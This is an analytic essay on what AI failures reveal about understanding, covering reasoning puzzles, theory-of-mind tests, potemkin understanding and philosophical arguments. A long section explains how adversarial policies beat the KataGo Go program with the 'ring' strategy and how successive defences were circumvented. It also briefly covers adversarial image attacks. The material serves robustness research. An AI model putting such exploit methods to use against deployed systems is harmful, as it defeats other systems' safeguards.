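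Later models seem to do better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that reason before they answer on altered stories, and reports that reasoning made them more robust. Some of the stories are ambiguous, however. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. Adu comes back into the room, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. As he opens the door he would expect it to be in the bag, but a moment later he might see it in the aquarium. A model could therefore answer "the bag" because it ignored the transparency or because it answered for the moment he opened the door.

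Even if a model still answers correctly when a problem is altered, this does not show how it reached the answer. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on a false-belief test to general mechanisms for detecting a mismatch between two things. Such mechanisms might work equally well for a photograph that no longer matches the scene, which involves nobody's beliefs.

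### Making a puzzle longer

Researchers can also keep a problem's rules the same and make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

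The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all set to reason at length before answering. They solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the exact procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason and carry out logical steps.

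Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the test. It made two main objections:

- **Output limits.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can write only so many. Some models had stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi and explained that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded.
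- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With three seats and six or more pairs, this is impossible, but the test had counted every failure to do it as a mistake.

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles. They added that the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The first objection is weaker. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks would fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, and the collapse came with well under 12 disks. Lawsen suggested that models give up early because they misjudge their limits. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, which is a mistake rather than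 a decision to stop. They replied to the point about programs that standard solutions are probably in the training data. Lawsen also acknowledged running too few trials for a firm result.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat had four seats, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty because, with four seats, even a huge puzzle needs only a simple routine in which one pair stays in the boat and fetches the others a pair at a time.

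In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report similar collapses on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They reason that a model following a real procedure should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But a model that follows the right procedure but occasionally slips would also fail quite abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi. If each move is correct with probability *p*, and one wrong move spoils the solution, the chance of success is *p* raised to the number of moves.

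| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |

A constant rate of slips doesn't fit all the results, though. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests that roughly one move in 40 is wrong. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at it. The rate of slips per move must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew.

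*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept a Tower of Hanoi puzzle at ten disks and varied how many moves the model had to list. The disks had scrambled labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and the instructions included a procedure for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer. This suggests that models can fail by losing track during a long calculation, even when they are given the method.

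Other software can make up for this weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

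## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple play

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, lost almost every game to an opponent that novices can beat. A general lack of skill can't explain these losses, because the best programs play far better than any person. The rules of Go also decide who has won, so researchers don't need anyone to judge whether an altered input still has the same right answer.

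### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The winner is the player whose stones occupy or surround more points at the end. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player who fills all the liberties of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, however well they play. It usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

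KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. From a position *x* where KataGo is to move, it follows the move leading to the position *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* · *P*(*c*) · √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*))

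*V*(*c*) is the average of the network's estimates for *c* and every position searched beyond it. *P*(*c*) is the probability that the network gave the move, *S* counts the positions searched from a given point onwards, and *α* sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search tries other moves too. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that seem worst for KataGo. Both terms depend on the network, so a serious error by the network can lead the search away from the moves that would reveal the error.

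KataGo learned by playing against itself, training its network to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the version attacked in the study played like a weak professional without search and better than any person with more than 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating was over 600 points above the top-ranked player's, a gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

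### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang's team trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing developed to beat one opponent. Their program started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It couldn't see KataGo's parameters, but it could run any position through KataGo's network, and it used the results to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers had it play a stronger version of KataGo or one with more search.

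The first policy exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed too early, while a few enemy stones still stopped much of its territory from counting under the computer rules it had trained on. The policy won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but failed when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new policy against the patched program.

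The new policy took 14% as much computing to train as KataGo, and found a much more serious weakness. It worked on the original, unpatched KataGo too:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the policy won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

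The policy is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. It chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

People can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, studied the policy's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. The same approach beat Leela Zero, another leading program. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of stones, whereas some misleading images no longer fool a classifier after a slight rotation.

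### The ring

The attacker starts by building a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains the method to players and advises them to start attacking the ring even if they seem certain to lose the race to capture.

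In one game Wang's team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The policy placed its small group from move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. The researchers think someone with a few months' experience might have found that move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% most of the way through, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

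To check that the ring itself was the problem, the researchers compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by a point at most, and didn't affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best moves were. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

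More search often corrects the mistake, as long as the search reaches the capture. Wang's team took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. But a policy trained against more search sets up captures that are further ahead. In a sample of its wins over KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for an earlier policy playing against less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

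### Defences against new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first about 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original policy won only 6% of games when KataGo played without search. Further training against the improved program brought the policy's win rate back to 47%, even when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

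In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two other defences. For the first, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest policy and the policy then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which information spreads across the board between nearby points one layer at a time, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer entirely on games against itself, and with enough search it played at the level of top professionals.

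They then trained new policies against each defended program:

| Defence | How the new policy won | Program's visits per move | Games the policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
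| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% |
| | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because some policies trained for much longer than others. Some attacks also relied on the program doing little search. For example, the policy that left many stones open to capture won only 4% of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits.

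Each defence worked against attacks already included in training. After Wu added positions from the December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training, the ring policy's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift policy won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues could then train another policy that used a larger ring. Training a reading system on distracting sentences gave similarly narrow protection. To a person, the rings are nearly the same, and anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others.

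The transformer's losses show that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, although a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite tests of ResTNet, which combines convolution with a transformer. It did better on a set of ring positions but still got some wrong. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested themselves is from May 2024, and the project had just begun to release larger, stronger ones.

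### What the network gets wrong

Wu suspects that KataGo counts the same liberties more than once. To count a group's liberties, a convolutional network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding any new liberties. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, the total comes back to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. If a ring has four liberties and the total goes round twice, the count reaches eight and the group looks much safer than it is.

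This would explain why breaking the ring corrects KataGo's evaluation. But a hand-written algorithm already gives the network liberty counts, so the network must either be counting again itself or be miscalculating something else, such as whether the group can escape. The transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, yet it makes a similar mistake. In one position on an 11 × 11 board, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits, although Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. The transformer's mistake weakens Wu's explanation but doesn't refute it, because a transformer might still learn to count in the same faulty way.

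Wang's team also compared the numbers inside KataGo's network for a position with a ring and the same position with the ring broken. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of numbers covering the board) differed across the whole board. The same channels had changed most in a version of KataGo trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared when the ring was already broken in both positions. These channels respond to rings, but the comparison doesn't show what they calculate, and the mistake may start in an earlier layer.

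Finding a wrong liberty count in these channels wouldn't be enough to confirm Wu's explanation, because KataGo might not use that count to choose its moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives an example of this problem in a network that predicts moves in a board game. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. When an attack made the network pick an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe read out. In those cases, the network contained the information needed to rule out the move but didn't choose accordingly. For KataGo, a stronger test would be to correct the suspected count inside the network and see whether the program then defends its ring.

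### Missing concept, faulty calculation or gap in practice

KataGo has almost certainly learned something about living groups, since it could hardly beat champions without judging correctly which groups will survive. It may have learned only a collection of cues that go with living groups in ordinary games, or it may have a sound general method that goes wrong for rings.

The paired positions suggest that the fault is specific to rings, because the error disappears when one stone breaks the ring and little else changes. The results of the defences are harder to explain by a single fault. If training had repaired a general method, that method should also have worked for larger rings and for rings around smaller groups. The gift attack also involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones and can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brings a dead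 enemy group back to life.

All of these positions come from policies trained to find mistakes, so they show that mistakes remain but not how common they are. Researchers could instead generate many unusual positions without using KataGo, half with rings and half with the ring broken by one stone. Players or a much deeper search could then establish which groups live. If KataGo misjudged only the rings, that would suggest a faulty calculation for one shape. Frequent errors on the other groups would suggest that it relies on cues from ordinary play.

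Self-play may explain how either fault survived. Large rings are rare in normal games, and when KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge them in the same way, so neither learns to attack them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, having ruled out convolution. They found that the weakness appeared early in training and grew as their programs got stronger. But nine rounds of training against policies that did attack rings failed to remove it, so the lack of such an opponent can't be the whole explanation. Each of those policies developed from the one before, so the selection was narrow. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many the researchers could try.

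A direct test would be to train two copies of the same network for the same length of time, one through self-play and the other against a varied population of opponents, and then attack both with equal effort. If only the self-play copy kept losing to rings, self-play training would be the cause. A program might also survive an attack without evaluating the position correctly, so researchers would need to check its evaluations as well as its results. An early version of KataGo resisted one of the attacks better than later versions did, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group in danger.

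## What a failure shows about understanding

When a network labels a panda "gibbon", many people conclude that it doesn't understand what a panda is. Written out in full, their argument looks like this:

1. A system that understands a concept responds to whatever matters for that concept and ignores whatever doesn't.
2. This change doesn't matter for the concept.
3. The change altered the system's answer.
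4. So the system doesn't understand the concept.

A matching argument covers over-invariance, where the change does matter but the answer stays the same.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise means that a system with understanding *always* responds correctly. By that standard, people understand very little. The online workers who took the HANS reading test can presumably read, but they got about a quarter of the items wrong. The premise is much more plausible if it means that such a system *usually* responds correctly, but then one wrong answer isn't enough to establish the conclusion.

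The second premise depends on researchers' judgment of what matters, which is sometimes wrong. Some of the "harmless" changes to handwritten digits turned a 3 into a 5. The arithmetic problem about donating loaves and muffins was ambiguous, so subtracting the donations, as some models did, may have been reasonable.

The third premise can also be false. Language models sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice. GPT-5.4's poor score on 11 questions about rules and exceptions most likely came from a fault in the test setup.

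The altered panda example supports the third premise, because the network gives the same wrong label every time. It also seems to support the second, although that is less simple than it looks. Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

### Recognition without comprehension

Gary Marcus has argued for years that models' failures show a lack of understanding. In 2018 he told Scientific American that image classifiers are easy to trick because they don't understand the scene as a whole. A network can name a dog's breed in a photograph it has never seen, but it doesn't know that the person is supposed to be walking the dog rather than the other way round. He makes the same complaint about language models in a passage quoted in *Against LLM reductionism*, saying that newer models improve mainly because they have more data about how people use words, and that they are still easy to break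 because they lack genuine comprehension. The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding one of the most profound illusions of our time* gives another example, a language model that can recite the rules of chess but can't play because it has no internal model of the board.

This argument is better than the one in numbered steps because it offers an explanation for a pattern of wrong answers instead of relying on a single one. If a model has only learned which words tend to follow which, it should recite rules well but apply them badly.

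But the explanation is about what happens inside the model, so bad moves alone can't confirm it. When the board-game network chose illegal moves under attack, it usually had an internal representation of the board on which those moves were illegal, but didn't use it.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure when a model only appears to understand something. They began by asking why exams work for people. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners know most of them. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake each time, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

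Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have, right or wrong.

- A keystone is a smallest set of texts *S* with the following property: if any *f* in *F*ₕ agrees with *f*\* on every text in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.
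- A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on every text in *S* but differs from *f*\* somewhere else. Each text on which it differs is a "potemkin".

By definition, a person who passes a keystone test has understood the concept. The same is true of a model only if every way it might misread the concept is also a way people might. If models can go wrong in other ways, an exam written for people may miss their mistakes.

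Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts to classify examples as fitting or not, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

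In a separate test of consistency, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the first three tasks, and in the last column how often a model contradicted itself. (The paper doubles the figures in the first and last columns so that guessing scores 100%. They are halved here.)

| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples | Contradicting itself |
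|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

These error rates are high for models that had just given correct definitions. They are also much better evidence than a single odd answer, because they come from thousands of labelled responses and nobody searched for inputs that would make a particular model fail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

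The weakest part of the study is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give such a combination of answers, but they didn't test any humans. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that students regularly pass exams by memorizing definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They simulated stricter keystones, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly, and found that this only modestly improved its chance of getting ten more right. They also give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. This evidence helps, but results from a few dozen human volunteers would have helped more.

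Some of the errors may also be disagreements. For the psychological biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases the posts showed. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable a single official answer can be for this sort of material. In the study, 117 people answered items from nine existing tests of social and moral judgement, humour and similar things, and they agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This criticism applies less to game theory, where a program could check the examples that models produced.

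Mancoridis and colleagues also measure misunderstanding with an automatic method that needs no human labels. A model answers an exam question correctly, writes related questions, answers them, and later grades its own answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. They call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, arguing that a model that grades its own correct answer as wrong must have misunderstood the concept.

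In their example, Claude knew that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather, and correctly answered that they are third cousins. Claude later rejected this answer. It may have a confused idea of what a cousin is, or it may have lost count of the generations. The figure is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every mistake is a misunderstanding, which the first premise leaves open.

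### Knowledge that a test can hide

Babies drop their favourite toys even though they seem to know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists showed babies a puppet show in which an object floated in mid-air, the babies stared at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall. They seem to drop their toys because they can't control their hands very well.

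Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to argue that researchers should treat machines as fairly as they treat babies, counting a failure against a system's competence only after ruling out more superficial reasons for it. Firestone proposes three ways to do this: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a task that suits it. Firestone's main examples are the experiments that blurred a network's view, restricted people to a network's labels, and let a network choose its own image crops. All of them made people and machines look more alike.

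A more recent example involves stories about what one character thinks another character thinks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than models that don't. On one of the tests, though, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. The models can't simply have lacked the ability to follow the story, since having a list of answers to choose from somehow made them do worse.

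This reply is easy to misuse, because someone can always suggest another hidden obstacle. It is informative only if its defender names the obstacle, removes it, and finds that the system then succeeds. Firestone accepts that some differences remain even after such obstacles are removed. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language because chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds. Nim learned some signs but never acquired the grammar. Similarly, nine convolutional networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another or touching it, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network hadn't learned it after a million. The pictures were simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can learn a task like this. Firestone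 concludes that these networks really lacked something. KataGo's losses to the ring belong in this group too, since it played by the normal rules with plenty of time to search.

Firestone's argument is less convincing when "competence" comes to mean what a network could have learned instead of what it knows. Many image networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", because they go by texture. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose textures they had scrambled between classes, the networks learned to go by shape. Firestone takes this as evidence that such networks could always use shape but had no need to. That is true of the design, but the original network still can't tell that the picture shows a cat, and retraining it produces a different network with different parameters.

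Firestone also warns against comparing machines with people at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar point in a talk that Marcus quotes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, saying that when language models make things up, they are doing "exactly what people do". If he is right, such mistakes are compatible with understanding, but it doesn't follow that the models understand anything, since a system that understood nothing would also make things up.

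### Goodman's riddle and the patterns people can't see

The second premise is that the change to the panda photograph doesn't matter. Ilyas and colleagues found that the faint patterns an attacker changes help predict the labels of ordinary photographs, so in one sense they matter a great deal. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects this finding to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about learning from experience.

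Every emerald examined so far is green. If "grue" means "green before some future time *t*, and blue after it", then every emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but only the second implies that emeralds will be blue after *t*. Nobody believes the second, though it is surprisingly hard to say why.

Whether "grue" or "green" seems artificial depends on which words a person grew up with. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before *t* and green after it, would need a date to define "green", as "grue before *t* and bleen after it". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have a long habit of using it. Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, traced the habit to evolution, which favoured ancestors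 who noticed similarities that were useful to them.

A network that learns from photographs is in the same position as someone looking at emeralds. In its training pictures, the visible shape of a panda and some faint patterns nearly always occur together. Both predict the label, and nothing in the pictures indicates which to rely on if the two ever predict different labels. An attacker alters a photograph so that they do. People go by the shape, as evolution has prepared them to, while the network relies heavily on the patterns. So its error doesn't show that it drew a conclusion its training data had ruled out.

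Quine's answer gives people a practical reason to trust their own sense of what is similar, but Buckner points out that it doesn't prove that other regularities are useless or unreal. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to people. Those contrasts are real features of the feathers. Networks that predict how proteins fold may also depend on complicated patterns that no person can grasp.

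A pattern can, however, be useful for prediction without being a feature of the thing in the picture. Buckner calls these patterns artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light was coming from, but its row of glowing discs was not in the scene. During a stay in Germany, Buckner regularly got a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision, when cycling through a forest where sunlight flickered through the trees. Although the aura was not part of the forest, it was a perfect sign of being there during that stay.

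Buckner suggests two ways to tell artifacts from real features. One is to see whether very different methods find the same pattern. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test, and found that patterns useful to a network trained with labels were much less useful to networks that learned in other ways, which gives some support to the view that the patterns are artifacts. The other is to change the pattern and see whether anything else changes. This makes sense for proteins, where chemists want to alter how a molecule folds. It is less help with photographs, because editing a picture of a panda does not change the animal, whether the edit is to a faint pattern or to the ears.

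Buckner also thinks there is usually no fact about what an artificially made image "really" shows. That seems right for images that look like television static, but it is harder to accept for the altered panda, since there was a panda in front of the camera. The label "gibbon" is wrong whichever regularity the network followed. Goodman's riddle undermines the step from that error to the claim that the network has learned nothing real about pandas. The network may have learned regularities that differ from the ones people use but give the same answers for nearly every photograph.

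### How hard someone had to look

How much a failure shows also depends on how long someone searched for it. Suppose system A fails on 0.1% of inputs and system B on 20%. A researcher tests one of them without knowing which and reports at least one failure.

| Inputs tried at random | Chance that A fails at least once | Chance that B fails at least once | Odds that the report gives in favour of B |
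|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 200 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 89.3% | 90 to 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | nearly 100% | 11 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | nearly 100% | 1 to 1 |

If the researcher tried one input and the system failed, the system is almost certainly B. After 10,000 tries, either system would almost certainly have failed at least once, so a failure doesn't help identify which one it is. Screenshots of a chatbot's silly answer usually have this problem, because readers see the one failure and don't know how many good answers came before it.

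More detailed reports are still informative. Over 10,000 tries, A should fail about 10 times and B about 2,000 times. If the first failure came on the 700th try, the system is almost certainly A, since B would practically never get through 699 tries without a failure. So nearly all the evidence comes from the failure rate and the effort it took to find a failure, rather than from the fact that one exists.

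Attacks on image networks are even further from random sampling, because they use the gradient to find inputs that random tries would almost never hit. Szegedy's team could make a network misclassify every digit, though random noise of about the same size rarely did. One successful attack is therefore almost no evidence of how often the network fails in ordinary use.

The attacks on image networks worked on nearly every photograph, with tiny changes and within seconds or minutes. This high success rate shows that misleading images lie close to almost everything the network classifies correctly. The KataGo results are strong evidence for a similar reason, since the attacking program won nearly every game and a person learned to copy the trick. By contrast, when developers of a defended system report that an attacker needed weeks and millions of queries to get one mistake, the mistake may matter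 for security but is weak evidence of what the system has learned.

Marcus's claim that language models are "easy to break" is at least the right kind of claim, because it is about how much effort it takes to make a model fail. To be convincing, it needs measurements of that effort on current models.

If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 random inputs, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would get them all right less than 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to inputs like the ones in the sample.

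### A machine with every answer on file

Even a system that never failed might understand nothing. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long version of Turing's imitation game. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge responds, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

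The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant until people find out how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

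Block argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because he is challenging the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition. He calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe, so the machine could not be built in practice.

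That seems right as a point about definitions, but it matters much less to somebody who wants to know about an actual computer. If no physical machine could hold the table, then passing the Turing test shows that a machine is doing something else. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the test in this way, arguing that no memorizing machine could pass it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

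Real tests are much smaller than an hour of free conversation. A thousand exam questions with their answers fit in a tiny file, so something very like Block's machine could get a perfect score on a published test. A stored list of answers wouldn't work on new questions, but shortcuts still might. Block suggested that a machine might get by with only a small table and some tricks, like a 1960s program that played a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and replied with a question about what else came to mind about him. The models that answered "entailment" whenever two sentences shared their words were using a similar trick, and it got them good scores on new sentences.

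### What a model's internals add

If Block is right that the process matters, researchers should examine it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review the findings so far in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three levels. A model might connect different descriptions of the same thing, connect things to facts about them, or find a principle that ties many facts together.

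Their main example of the first level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal numbers. Researchers at Anthropic checked three things about it:

- It became active when the bridge came up, in many languages and in photographs, even if the text never named the bridge.
- It reached its highest values only for this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.
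- When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude steered every conversation to the bridge and, when they asked about its physical form, replied that it *was* the bridge.

The third check is the most important because a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses, but changing this feature changed the answers. Block's machine has no comparable feature. Its table lists "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" as separate entries, connected only by the programmers' care.

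For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after it seems to have stopped learning, it fairly suddenly begins to solve new examples too, and measures of its internal complexity fall. A lookup table can't do that, because it needs another entry for every new case.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models working on a block-stacking puzzle whose familiar words have been replaced with unrelated ones. Ordinary language models almost always fail this version. Reasoning models do better, and as they reason, their internal representations of the puzzle's parts come to reflect the parts' roles in the puzzle instead of the words' usual meanings. Inserting these later representations early in the reasoning improved the results, so they seem to help the model solve the puzzle.

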